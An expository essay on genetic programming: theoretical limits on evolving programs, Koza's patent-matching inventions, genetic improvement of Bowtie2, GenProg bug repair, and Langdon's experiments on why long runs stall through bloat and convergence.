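Naming large numbers is a better test of invention than it sounds. A program can name a large number by adding, a much larger one by multiplying, and a larger one again by taking powers, and no fixed method stays the best. The largest number that any program of *N* bits can name is called BB(*N*), after a puzzle called the Busy Beaver. It grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so evolution in the model always has room for improvement.

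A mutation is itself a small program, which takes the current organism and outputs a new one. Shorter mutations are more likely, with each extra bit halving the probability. If the new organism names a larger number, it replaces the old one. Chaitin compared how many attempts three kinds of search need to reach a fitness of BB(*N*):

| Kind of search | Attempts needed | For *N* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
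| Exhaustive search, which tries programs without building on earlier ones | about 2<sup>*N*</sup> | about 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Cumulative random evolution | between *N*<sup>2</sup> and *N*<sup>3</sup> | 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Intelligent design, which picks the best mutation every time | about *N* | about 100 |

These growth rates leave out constant factors, so the last column only shows how far apart they are. Random evolution is much closer to the intelligent designer than to exhaustive search.

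The proof uses a number called Omega, the probability that a program made of random bits will eventually stop. Anyone who knew the first *N* binary digits of Omega could work out which programs of up to *N* bits stop, and so could find BB(*N*). The organism carries an estimate of Omega that is slightly too low, and a useful mutation corrects one more digit. A designer makes the corrections in order, which takes *N* steps, while random evolution has to wait for each one. But a mutation that corrects digit *k* only has to specify *k*, so it is short and occurs about once in every *k*(log *k*)<sup>2</sup> attempts. The waits add up to slightly more than *N*<sup>2</sup> attempts.

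The weak point is the test. If a mutation makes the estimate of Omega too high, the organism runs for ever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell whether another program will stop. Chaitin therefore gave the model an oracle, an imaginary device that always knows. The oracle does more than keep the search from getting stuck. Each time it accepts or rejects a correction, it reveals a digit that no computer could reliably have worked out. Much of the speed of evolution in the model comes from an evaluator that nobody can build. A real search has to set a time limit and throw away slow programs that might have been good. (The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, asks for a proof that a change will help before making it.)

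Chaitin simplified other things too. His model has one organism instead of a population, a single mutation can rewrite all of it, and programs have unlimited time and memory. The model counts attempts, not the computing each attempt takes, so it can't be used to predict how quickly a real computer would make progress. It does show that random changes can be an efficient way to search if each success builds on the last and the test is perfect.

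### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known of the no-free-lunch theorems. They showed that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice do equally well on average across every possible way of scoring a finite set of candidates. For example, if three programs can each pass or fail, there are eight possible sets of results. Any method that tests two of the programs will find at least one pass in six of the eight.

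Yampolskiy used these theorems in 2015 to argue that a search through all possible designs for a mind is infeasible, because nothing is known that would narrow it down. That seems too pessimistic. Under nearly all possible ways of scoring candidates, similar candidates get unrelated scores, but real problems are rarely like this. If a neural network learns well at one learning rate, it will usually learn about as well at a slightly different one, and a search that uses this fact beats a blind one. Test results, error messages and existing code also provide information about the problem that a search can use.

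So the theorems set no limit on how fast a program can improve at the tasks people care about, but they do rule out an improver that is best at everything. A program that gets better at improving sorting routines may get no better, or even worse, at improving something else.

### What can evolve from scores alone

Leslie Valiant's theory of evolvability treats evolution as a restricted kind of learning. Candidates approximate an ideal function, which gives the best response to every situation, and selection depends only on how well each candidate does on average. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if variation and selection can get close to the ideal while the number of generations, the population size and the number of trials all grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the number of trials grows as the third power, for example, doubling the problem's size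 multiplies that number by eight, whereas exponential growth would square it.

Valiant proved that some simple functions are evolvable when all inputs are equally likely, such as checking whether every feature on a certain list is present. Other functions, such as parity, are not evolvable. An example of parity is a row of 100 switches and a lamp that lights when an odd number of the switches in some secret group are on. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible groups. Every wrong guess at the group predicts the lamp correctly exactly half the time, even if it is wrong by a single switch, so selection cannot favor guesses that are closer to the right one.

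A program that has access to the individual examples can solve the same problem easily. Each example gives an equation about which switches belong to the group, and slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough to find the group with school algebra. Turing expected this advantage for an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness instead of just measuring it. Valiant's limit therefore applies to searches that learn only from a total score, as much of genetic programming does, but not to a system that uses information about which tests failed and why. If some of the examples are wrong, though, nobody knows a fast general method for finding the group, even with access to every example.

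### Hard fitness landscapes

Biologists often picture evolution as climbing a landscape. Each genome is a point whose height is its fitness and whose neighbours are one mutation away. At a local peak, no single mutation increases fitness. Biologists have traditionally assumed that a population under selection reaches some local peak fairly quickly, even if a higher one exists elsewhere.

Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, proved that this can be false. Mutations interact, so one that helps in some genomes can do harm in others. On some landscapes with a single peak, a population that accepts one helpful mutation at a time cannot reach the peak in a feasible time because the uphill path is too long. Other landscapes are rugged, with pairs of mutations that each reverse the other's effect. For example, each might be harmful alone but the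 two helpful together. On some of these rugged landscapes, no evolutionary process can find even a local peak quickly, including one that sometimes accepts a loss to get past an obstacle. This stronger result depends on an unproven conjecture about local search that most computer scientists believe.

A population that never reaches a peak can keep improving. Kaznatcheev also showed that on hard landscapes the benefit of nearby mutations must shrink more slowly than exponentially, following a power law, which is the pattern in Lenski's bacteria. Hard landscapes may therefore explain the bacteria's decades of slowing but continuing gains, though how common such landscapes are in nature is still an open question.

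The rugged case is more serious for programs because the conjecture covers every efficient method, not only random mutation. In the worst cases, even a clever editor with a complete description of the landscape would get stuck. But developers want a program that is good enough, and one well below any peak may be. They can also change the landscape by writing the program in a different language or by giving credit for partial solutions. Outside data can suggest which changes would help, so the theorem limits the search for the best program more than the search for a useful one.

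### The Kolmogorov bound

The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A file of a million zeros has low complexity, since a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record can produce it.

Most computers generate "random" numbers from a formula and a starting value, called a seed. Anyone with the code, the fitness function, the settings and the seed can therefore repeat a run of genetic programming exactly, so the winning program can't have a higher Kolmogorov complexity than those four things combined. A very short program can count upwards for ever without repeating itself, so this limit doesn't imply the stronger conclusion Yampolskiy quotes, that longer runs or larger populations must eventually stop producing new solutions.

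Yampolskiy describes a proof by Mahoney about a program that keeps rewriting itself without any input. The complexity of its *n*th version grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*, because each version adds only the information needed to identify it. After a trillion versions, the number of generations in the history of life, the program would have gained only about 40 bits, the equivalent of five letters of plain text.

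But Kolmogorov complexity does not measure usefulness or running time. AlphaZero started with only the rules of the game and a learning procedure, yet it became far stronger. In principle, its trained network is no more complex than the original code, settings and random numbers combined. A closed program can become much more capable without becoming more complex in this sense, because it has carried out work that the original code only described. Yampolskiy suggests a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible, on the grounds that a program able to rewrite itself to solve a problem could already solve it. This argument also leaves out running time. A rewrite that cuts the time for an answer from a million years to one second is a large practical improvement.

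The bound rises when information comes in from outside. One megabyte of new data can raise it by as much as 8 million bits. The added complexity is not always useful, since a megabyte of coin tosses adds just as much but contains no information about the program's task. A fitness function contributes only the information in its own code and test data, however many times the search uses it. If the score comes from new measurements or from people using the program, each round can add new information but takes longer.

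## How genetic programming works and what it has produced

Researchers tried several versions of genetic programming in the 1980s. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, set out the standard method in a 1992 book and spent the next two decades applying it to engineering problems.

### The algorithm, step by step

Most systems store each program as a tree. In the formula *x* × (*x* + 1), the multiplication is at the top, with *x* on one branch and the addition on the other. The addition has its own branches, *x* and 1. Every branch produces a number, so the computer can replace any branch with another and still have a formula that runs. Friedberg's learner could change only one instruction at a time, but these systems can move a useful piece whole from one program to another.

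A person chooses the building blocks and the fitness function, and a run then goes like this:

1. The computer builds a first population of random trees. It picks an operation for the top of each tree, then fills in the branches at random up to a depth limit. Varying the limit gives a mix of sizes and shapes.
2. It scores every program.
3. The computer picks parents by tournament. It draws a few programs at random, and the one with the best score becomes a parent.
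4. In crossover, it chooses a random branch in each of two parents and swaps them, which makes two children.
5. In mutation, it replaces a random branch of a parent with a new random branch. It may also copy some parents unchanged.
6. The children form the next population, and the computer returns to step 2. It stops when a program scores well enough or the run reaches a set number of generations.

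Suppose the task is to find a formula that fits five points: (0, 1), (1, 3), (2, 7), (3, 13) and (4, 21). They come from *x*² + *x* + 1, but the computer has only the points. The building blocks are addition, subtraction, multiplication, *x* and the number 1. The score is the total error, so lower is better. For example, *x* × *x* gives 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16. The errors are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so its score is 15. To keep the example small, each population has four programs and each tournament has two entrants.

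| First population | Error | After one generation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* × *x* | 15 | *x* × (*x* + 1) | 5 |
| *x* + 1 | 30 | *x* × (1 + 1) | 25 |
| 1 + 1 | 37 | *x* + 1 | 30 |
| *x* − 1 | 40 | *x* | 35 |

In the first generation, *x* × *x* beats *x* − 1 in one tournament, and *x* + 1 beats 1 + 1 in another. Crossover swaps the second *x* of *x* × *x* with the whole of *x* + 1. One child is *x* × (*x* + 1), which has an error of only 5, and the other is *x*. Then *x* + 1 wins another tournament and is copied unchanged into the next generation. *x* × *x* also wins again, but mutation replaces its second *x* with 1 + 1, which makes it worse.

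In the second generation, *x* × (*x* + 1) and *x* + 1 each win a tournament. Crossover replaces the *x* in *x* + 1 with *x* × (*x* + 1), which gives *x* × (*x* + 1) + 1. Its error is zero, so the run stops.

These draws were lucky, and a real run would need far more programs. But *x* + 1 was only the third best of four when it supplied the part the winner needed, which is why tournaments leave mediocre programs some chance. The example is also small enough to solve without evolution, since these building blocks form only 2,160 trees with three operations, compared with about two trillion with ten.

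Selection is stronger in real settings. *From Score to Diagnosis* (2026) ran gplearn, a common genetic programming tool, with 500 programs and tournaments of 20. A program from the worse half of the population wins such a tournament only if all 20 entrants come from that half, which happens about once in a million tournaments, compared with once in four when there are two entrants. Such strong selection reduces variety, and long runs often stall as the programs become alike and fill with useless code. The same study ran another tool, PySR, with 15 separate populations of 33 programs each, which makes it harder for one early success to spread through all of them.

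### Koza's inventions

*Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) counts 76 results that met at least one of eight criteria for competing with people. A result qualifies if, for example, it matches a patented invention, would be publishable as new science, or performs comparably to human-written programs in a contest. The criteria vary a lot in difficulty, and the list includes both an antenna for a NASA space mission and a soccer-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written ones.

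Of the 31 genetic programming results that involve patents, 29 do the same job as a patented invention, and the other two are inventions new enough to patent.

Koza's group designed electrical circuits by evolving programs that added components and connections to a very simple starting circuit, often a single wire. A simulator measured how each finished circuit behaved. The goal of one run was a filter that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. The best circuit in the random first population had a single capacitor, which filters a little. The final circuit was a ladder with seven rungs, each with a capacitor and an inductor, and it infringed a patent from 1917. Random assembly almost never gets several parts right at once, so the run depended on a circuit with one added component filtering slightly better than a circuit with none.

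The search usually produced a different design from the human one. Koza's group set out to match six recent circuit patents and six lens patents, and only one result in each set infringed the original. Popular Science (2006) described an evolved telescope eyepiece with a field of view 10 degrees wider than the 55 degrees of the competing patented design. Inventions like this took between a day and a month each, and the computers used more than $3,000 of electricity a month.

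Matching a patent is easier than inventing something, because the researchers already know that a solution exists and what it has to do. Recognising a new invention can be harder than producing one. In *Origin of the Patents* (MIT Technology Review, 2001), Koza said that his programs had probably already produced original inventions, "but we don't know it". An expert would have had to look through tens of thousands of surviving programs to find them.

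The two new inventions came in 2002, in a field with a clear measure of success. Both concern controllers, the devices that keep a furnace at a set temperature or a motor at a set speed. The most common type, the PID controller, reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Engineers use standard rules to set how strongly it reacts to each. The genetic programming run produced better rules, as well as controllers of a different type that beat PID controllers using the standard rules. Koza and two colleagues received a US patent for both inventions in 2005.

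That run took 28.8 days on a machine with 1,000 Pentium II processors, when the group's typical run took 3.4 days. Koza lined up the group's results with the computers that produced them:

| Machine | Years | Processor cycles per day | Human-competitive results | Most advanced kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Lisp machine | 1987–1994 | 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 0 | Toy problems |
| 64-node Transtech | 1994–1997 | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 2 | Results unrelated to patents |
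| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 4.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 12 | Matches for twentieth-century patents |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2 | Circuits complete with their physical layout |
| 1,000-node Pentium II | 2000–2002 | 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 12 | Matches for six patents from 2000 and 2001, then two new inventions |

Koza concluded that genetic programming produces more intricate results when given more computing power, and predicted that such results would become more frequent as computers improved. The table gives some support to his conclusion, but it doesn't isolate the effect of computing power, because the group's methods also changed over these years and the group chose which problems to attempt on each machine.

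Even if computing power accounts for all of the progress, the returns are modest. Each step up in difficulty took roughly ten times as much computing as the one before, so computing would have to grow exponentially for results to advance at a steady pace. The extra power also came from buying faster machines, and nothing the programs invented improved the next search, so all of this was first-order improvement.

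### Improving code that already works

Genetic improvement applies the same method to software that people have already written. The population consists of patches, which are short lists of edits such as deleting a line or copying one from elsewhere in the program. The computer applies each patch to the original program, runs the result on test data, and compares its answers and speed with the original's.

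In *Optimising Existing Software with Genetic Programming*, William Langdon and Mark Harman reported the most striking gain. A patch that changed seven lines of Bowtie2, a 50,000-line program, made it run 70 times faster on average. Bowtie2 finds where short pieces of DNA from a scanner fit in a reference genome.

The 70-fold speedup depended heavily on the test conditions. It compares the patched program with the first release of Bowtie2, on pieces of DNA 36 letters long from one type of scanner. The search had scored candidate programs on the same kind of data, although the final test used fresh examples. The patched program's matches were very slightly better than the original's. *Performance of genetic programming optimised Bowtie2 on genome comparison and analytic testing* (Langdon, 2015) reports later tests on artificial sequences of 100 to 400 letters. The average speed gain was 27%,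 and individual tests ranged from 8% to 46%. Accuracy fell slightly, by up to 2.5 percentage points on the longest sequences. Langdon acknowledges that Bowtie2's developers had not optimised it for the original task, which left the search plenty of room to improve it.

The search took about one day on one processor. Over the next two and a half years, Bowtie2's developers made hundreds of changes by hand, three of which matched lines in the seven-line patch. Langdon added the other four lines to the newer release, and they still made it faster. This is good evidence that a search can find real improvements much sooner than people happen to find them. But the developers were not trying to find the same seven lines, and their work raised accuracy by up to four percentage points on some tests, which the patch did not do.

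Langdon and several colleagues later improved BarraCUDA, a DNA-matching program for graphics chips. They evolved a population of 1,000 patches for 50 generations, running each on about 160,000 pieces of DNA. Patches that gave equivalent answers in less time could become parents. The new version ran up to three times faster on pairs of 36-letter sequences, but typically only about 10% faster on pairs of 100-letter ones. The researchers had evolved separate versions for two chips, which they merged by hand before releasing the program in 2015.

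The method can also adapt code to different hardware. *Genetic improvement of GPU software*, by Langdon, Lam and colleagues, describes experiments in which genetic programming converted ordinary code from gzip, a file-compression program, into code that runs in parallel.

### Repairing bugs with GenProg

GenProg, from the universities of Virginia and New Mexico, evolves patches that fix bugs. It needs a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. Statements that run only in failing tests are the most likely to contain the bug, so they get a weight of 1. Statements that also run in passing tests get 0.1, and statements that no test runs get 0.

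Mutation picks a statement according to these weights, then deletes it, replaces it or inserts another statement before it. The new code always comes from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a large program probably does the right thing somewhere. Crossover joins two parents' lists of edits and drops each edit with a probability of one half. A patch scores points for every test it passes, and double for those that originally failed. To save time, GenProg first scores patches on all the originally failing tests and a random tenth of the others, then runs the full set only on the most promising patches.

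In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues tried GenProg on 105 bugs in eight open-source programs totaling 5.1 million lines. For each bug they ran ten searches in parallel, with populations of 40 patches and at most ten generations. They reported repairs for 55 bugs. The 105 attempts cost a total of $403 in rented computing, or $7.32 per repair, and a successful repair took 96 minutes on average. For comparison, one company with a public reward scheme was paying outside programmers about $17 for each non-trivial fix.

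Three years later, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found that GenProg had correctly fixed only 2 of the 105 bugs. For 37 of the 55 reported repairs, none of the patches gave the right output even on the original tests, because some test scripts had checked only that the program finished without signalling an error. Of the 110 patches that did give the right output on those tests, 104 amounted to deleting a feature or a check. The cost was therefore about $200 per correct fix, plus the work of identifying the correct fixes. Also, 36 of the 105 bugs were not really bugs, since they came from deliberate changes to what the program did.

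Qi and colleagues also built a much simpler system, Kali, which can only remove functionality. Kali correctly fixed three of the bugs, one more than GenProg. When they gave GenProg better tests for the bugs it had fixed incorrectly, it found no patches.

They suggest two explanations. The first is that only one test failed for most of the bugs, so a patch either passed it or did no better than the original program. Evolution therefore had no partial successes to build on, and a rival system that searched at random reportedly found patches in fewer trials. The second is that GenProg's edits could rarely produce a correct patch. A different repair system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the bugs, but GenProg's edits could produce only three of those patches. This second problem looks like the deeper one, because a system called Prophet, which used past human fixes to identify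 promising patches, correctly repaired 14 of the same bugs.

This helps explain why genetic programming did so much better on Bowtie2. Running time is a graded score, so a patch that saves a little time counts as progress, and there are often several ways to save time.

### Where genetic programming is competitive now

The worked example is a case of symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits some data. Genetic programming remains strongest at this task. The formulas are short, a computer can score one in a fraction of a second, and a nearly correct formula usually scores better than a bad one. The tools also combine evolution with other methods. PySR, for example, uses evolution to find the shape of a formula and a standard numerical method to adjust its constants.

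According to *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025), genetic programming is still central to many symbolic regression systems. In a 2024 comparison, the genetic programming tool Operon, without special tuning, beat two newer methods built on transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Genetic programming can also work from few observations, which suits fields where data are rare or expensive, while some neural-network methods have used up to a million samples.

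Language models trained to find formulas are catching up with genetic programming. In *Finetuning Large Language Model as an Effective Symbolic Regressor* (2025), two models using an existing prompting method averaged 0.434 and 0.506 across five benchmarks. A model with extra training for the task averaged 0.969, which the paper calls "highly competitive" with PySR. *AgenticEvolve* (October 2026) still used PySR as its genetic programming system in a comparison with several language-model systems on twelve problems from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science.

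Exact rankings of methods are hard to trust because studies use different data, settings and amounts of computing. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) nearly doubled the number of methods in SRBench, a shared benchmark for symbolic regression, and asked researchers to agree on standard tuning and computing limits.

Researchers increasingly combine evolutionary methods with language models. The Humies Awards, an annual competition for human-competitive results from evolutionary methods, gave a silver award in 2025 to a system in which a language model writes optimisation algorithms. The 2026 finalists include ShinkaEvolve, which also uses language models to evolve programs. They also include quantum circuits produced by grammatical evolution, a close relative of genetic programming that doesn't need language models.

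### Starting from scratch or from existing code

A search that starts from scratch has to find every part of the program, so its successes tend to be small, such as formulas, filters, lenses and controllers. In an article for The Conversation, Langdon and a co-author repeated a common criticism, that genetic programming can't even evolve the sort of program expected of a first-year undergraduate. But starting from scratch also lets the search find designs that people had not considered, as it did for most of the patents Koza's group tried to match.

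Starting from existing code makes it possible to improve programs with thousands or millions of lines, because the search leaves nearly all of them unchanged and has little to find. Suppose the search made each of the seven edits to Bowtie2 by picking one of 50,000 lines to change and one of 50,000 lines to put there. Specifying the whole patch would take roughly 220 bits, while the text of the program takes millions. So the 70-fold gain in a day shows how quickly a search can adjust a program that people spent years writing, but it is little evidence of how quickly a search could have written one.

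Existing code also limits what the search can find. Rearranging lines can remove wasted work, but it is unlikely to produce a method that the program doesn't already contain in some form. A faster DNA-matching program shortens later trials slightly, but it does not improve how the search generates the next edit.

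## Why long genetic programming runs stall

Lenski's bacteria kept improving for tens of thousands of generations, although the gains got smaller. William Langdon, whose seven-line patch sped up Bowtie2, wanted to know whether evolving programs would also keep improving. He ran genetic programming for far longer than usual, eventually up to a million generations. Several obstacles limited the programs' improvement, and faster computers would not remove most of them.

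### Programs that grow without getting better

*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) used a small puzzle, the six-input multiplexer. Two inputs form an address that picks out one of the other four, and the program must output that input's value. Each input is 0 or 1, so there are 64 cases, and a program's score is the number it gets right. Programs combined the six inputs using the logical operations AND, OR, NAND and NOR. All new programs came from crossover, without mutation.

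In a typical run with 500 programs, the whole population had a perfect score by generation 312, but the programs kept growing. One from generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, of which only 111 affected its output. Researchers call this growth "bloat".

Bloat happens because crossover is less likely to break a large program than a short one. If nearly all of a program is useless code, the branch that crossover replaces will probably be useless too, and the child will still work. When two perfect parents had a child that failed, the parent that supplied the top of the child's tree was smaller than average 90% of the time. Selection removes the failures, so average size gradually rises even though size itself doesn't improve the score.

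Much of the useless code sits below a branch that always gives the same answer. For example, *x* AND (NOT *x*) is always 0, and 0 AND any expression, however large, is also 0. In the 500 generations after the population became perfect, 99.6% of children had changed only in code below a constant like this.

Langdon suggests that bloat has a limit. If *C* of a program's *S* instructions matter, crossover at a random point hits one of them with probability *C*/*S*, so a population of *N* programs has about *N* × *C*/*S* damaging crossovers per generation. This number falls to one when *S* reaches *N* × *C*. Well beyond that size, nearly every child works, so selection has little to remove and program size drifts up or down at random. About 497 instructions mattered in the first run, which puts the limit for 500 programs at roughly 250,000 instructions.

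Langdon then ran ten populations of 50 programs for 100,000 generations with no cap on size. The largest program in each run had between 3.6 million and 115 million instructions, but by the end of the run the average size was at most 6% of that peak. Over the runs, the average program typically had about 42,500 instructions, compared with a predicted limit of around 25,000. The prediction was reasonably close for a rough formula, especially as Langdon had to guess how many instructions mattered in these runs. Only two of the ten populations solved the puzzle.

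Langdon also looked for building blocks, meaning good pieces of code that crossover copies from program to program. In most perfect programs, the only branch that solved the puzzle was the whole program. Crossover sometimes put one whole working program inside another, but these doubled programs did not spread. Langdon counted only branches that solved the entire puzzle, so he would have missed useful parts, such as code that reads the address.

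### Populations that converge on one behaviour

A program that solves the multiplexer puzzle perfectly cannot improve, so the puzzle can't show whether long runs keep finding better programs. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, switched to evolving programs to match the curve *x*<sup>6</sup> − 2*x*<sup>4</sup> + *x*<sup>2</sup> at 48 points. They scored each program by its average error, which can almost always get a little smaller.

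| Population | Runs | Generations | Improvements per run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | Under 10,000 | 389 to 3,583 | All came close to the curve |
| 500 | 6 | 24,000 to 112,000 | 664 to 5,852 | Four came close |
| 48 | 11 | 143,000 to 1,000,000 | 3 to 2,921 | None solved it |

Most runs ended early because the programs had grown too large, up to almost 400 million instructions. Only four runs, all with populations of 48 programs, reached a million generations, and they produced 11, 8, 7 and 3 improvements. Each of these runs tested 48 million programs, while each run with a population of 4,000 tested at most 40 million. Large populations therefore made far more progress in a few thousand generations than tiny ones did in a million, after testing a similar number of programs.

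Small populations do badly partly because one behaviour quickly takes over. In a population of 500, a late improvement spread to every program in about six generations. The programs still had different code, but they all got the same score, so selection had almost nothing to work with. Each tournament had seven entrants. If *x* of the *N* programs are worse than the rest, the number of tournaments that include at least one of them is:

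2*N* × (1 − (1 − *x*/*N*)<sup>7</sup>)

For small *x*, this is about 14*x*. If one program among 500 is worse than the others, only about 14 of the 1,000 tournaments in a generation include it, and chance decides the winners of the rest.

In one of the million-generation runs, the best program from generation 19 onwards returned about 0.077 for every input. Earlier programs had come close to the curve at more of the 48 points, but their average error was larger than the constant's, so they died out. The population then stayed at the same score for the rest of the run.

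Langdon and Banzhaf's use of crossover alone may have made convergence worse. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) describes earlier experiments in which populations without mutation soon began to converge. In Langdon and Banzhaf's larger populations, as in the bacteria, improvements became rarer and smaller but never stopped completely. One population of 500 found its last improvement in generation 108,763, shortly before it ran out of memory.

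### Code moved out of its context

Much of the code in larger programs depends on what surrounds it, unlike *x* + 1 in a formula, which means the same thing wherever it appears. An instruction to add a price to a running total works only where the program has a price and a total, and usually only inside the right loop. Crossover copies code into a new place without checking that it will work there. Yampolskiy quotes a 2009 critique in which Woodward and Bai argued that crossover works poorly on programs mainly because the exchanged code loses its context. They found no evolved program in the literature with more than two nested loops.

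Some ways of storing programs make this worse. In grammatical evolution, a program is a list of numbers, and each number picks one option from a set of grammar rules. If a rule offers five kinds of statement, the number 12 picks option 2, because 12 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. That choice determines which rule the next number applies to, so changing one early number can change the meaning of all the later ones. *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf, 2021) describes an experiment in which a few small mutations in a row turned many correct programs into invalid ones.

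Other languages tolerate random edits much better. Push, a language designed for genetic programming, keeps each type of data on its own stack, and the computer skips any instruction that lacks its inputs. The usual mutation method for Push inserts new instructions and then deletes some at random, instead of overwriting whole blocks. In *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025) chose the settings with the best record for the PushGP system, and those settings used no crossover.

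Bryson and Ofria (2013), in *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, measured how much a programming language affects the evolution of programs written in it. They used Avida, in which programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. They tested each instruction set with 200 populations in each of seven environments, for about 12,000 generations on average. Two changes clearly helped in most environments. One let an instruction name each of its inputs separately, and the other split a combined input and output instruction in two. Most other changes had no consistent effect, and some did harm. A better language therefore makes random edits more productive, but few of the sensible-looking changes they tried made a large difference.

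### Changes that never reach the output

A mutation's effect can also be lost before it reaches the program's result. Both 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 give 8, so if a mutation turns the first sum into the second, the rest of the program runs as before. Addition turns two numbers into one, so it usually destroys information. A change deep in a tree has to pass through many such steps to reach the output, and it can disappear at any of them.

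Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, measured how often changing a value inside a program leaves its output the same. He evolved ten populations of 50,000 programs for 1,000 generations to calculate the first 20 Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. He then took one program from each run, replaced the value at every point with a random number, one point at a time, and checked all 20 answers. Out of 9,743,720 such tests, 99.7% gave the same answer as before.

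A change to a value can be lost before it reaches the program's output. Multiplying by zero, for instance, gives zero however wrong the other number is. The size of the change made little difference, since adding 1 to a value had almost the same effect as replacing it with a random number. But the share of changes that reached the output fell exponentially with their distance from it, and was between *e*<sup>−*d*/3</sup> and *e*<sup>−*d*/5</sup> at *d* levels. A change ten levels away has roughly a 4% to 14% chance of affecting the output. Langdon concluded that most single changes beyond five to seven levels can't affect the score.

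Bloat makes this much worse. Langdon and Banzhaf found that large evolved trees have about the same shape as random ones, with a depth of about √(2π × size). A tree of a million instructions is therefore about 2,500 levels deep, and almost any change to it leaves its score unchanged. Selection can't favour a change that doesn't affect the score, so Langdon (2021), in *Evolving Open Complexity*, describes the evolution that follows as a random walk. He proposes building large systems from many small programs side by side, so that most mutations happen within 10 to 100 levels of the point where the system meets its environment. His results with Fibonacci programs suggest that 100 levels would be far too many for programs of that kind.

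Langdon (2024) reports that human-written C and C++ programs also often give the same results after an edit to their source code, especially when the edit is deeply nested. He thinks this helps explain why software companies prefer to test modules separately instead of testing only the complete system.

The loss is less severe in some kinds of program. *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2026) describes runs that evolved lists of instructions that store their results in shared registers, instead of trees in which everything passes through one point at the top. The task was to predict a chaotic series of numbers. The runs reached 100,000 generations and programs of 4 million instructions, and typically found hundreds of improvements in their later stages. Almost all the instructions moved information between registers without destroying it. The long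 programs still tolerated most random changes, so some of the problem remained.

### Beginners' programming problems

Multiplexers and curves are not much like ordinary software. In 2015 Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector published 29 problems that many researchers have used since. The problems come from introductory textbooks and programming competitions, and *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) puts their difficulty at the level of an average beginner. A program has to work out the task from examples of inputs and correct outputs.

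Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf surveyed 54 papers that used these problems. At least one paper reported a solution for all but three of them:

- Collatz Numbers: halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and count how many numbers appear before the sequence reaches 1.
- Wallis Pi: approximate a fraction of π by multiplying a long series of fractions.
- Word Stats: count the words of each length in a text, as well as its sentences and their average length.

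Papers often reported success on problems with a direct route from input to output, such as finding the smallest of four numbers. Results were worse on problems that needed repeated steps or had several parts. A program that correctly counts sentences but prints nothing gets no credit for the count, so selection does not favour it. Sobania and colleagues recommend scoring the steps towards a solution as well as the final output.

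Changing the selection method has already helped. A tournament adds up a program's errors across all the examples, which hides the difference between a program that is mediocre at everything and one that is excellent at a few hard cases. Lexicase selection shuffles the examples, keeps only the programs that do best on the first, then keeps the best of those on the second, and so on until one program is left or the examples run out. A program that excels at only a few examples can therefore become a parent when those examples come first. The curve-fitting programs that lost to a constant might have survived under this method. However, on problems with a yes-or-no answer, the winning programs often fail on new examples.

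In 2021 Helmuth and Peter Kelly published a harder set of 25 problems. According to Hernandez and colleagues, ordinary lexicase selection solved 13 of them, and a version that tests each generation on only a sample of the examples solved 17. They then compared PushGP with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, by running PushGP 100 times on each problem and asking GPT-4o for 100 independent answers. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

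| Method | Information provided | Problems solved out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| PushGP | 200 examples | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 200 examples | 15 |
| GPT-4o | Written description | 13 |
| GPT-4o | Description and 200 examples | 18 |

The totals are close, but GPT-4o was much more reliable when given both kinds of information, solving ten problems in at least 97 of 100 attempts. PushGP solved only five problems in more than half of its runs, and it solved six others in three runs or fewer. A PushGP run also produces up to 1.2 million programs, while each GPT-4o attempt produced one. However, GPT-4o had learned from a huge amount of code beforehand, and Hernandez and colleagues did not try to equalise the total computing used.

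PushGP still solved five problems that GPT-4o never solved, and together they solved 23 of the 25. But PushGP depended heavily on examples, and solved only 14 problems when it had 50 examples instead of 200. Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf (2021) also found similar totals in *Choose Your Programming Copilot*, an earlier comparison of genetic programming with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. They nevertheless judged genetic programming too immature for practical use, because it was slow, often produced bloated code and usually needed many examples that people had to label by hand.

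### Yampolskiy's verdict in 2018

On 1 April 2016, Roman Yampolskiy joked online that Google was laying off programmers because software would now evolve by itself. Some journalists took it seriously, so he set out to explain why nobody develops software this way. For his 2018 paper, he searched the literature for non-trivial programs that had been evolved from scratch without human help, and found none. He counted a program as non-trivial if an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it, and he allowed the evolved programs to use existing software libraries.

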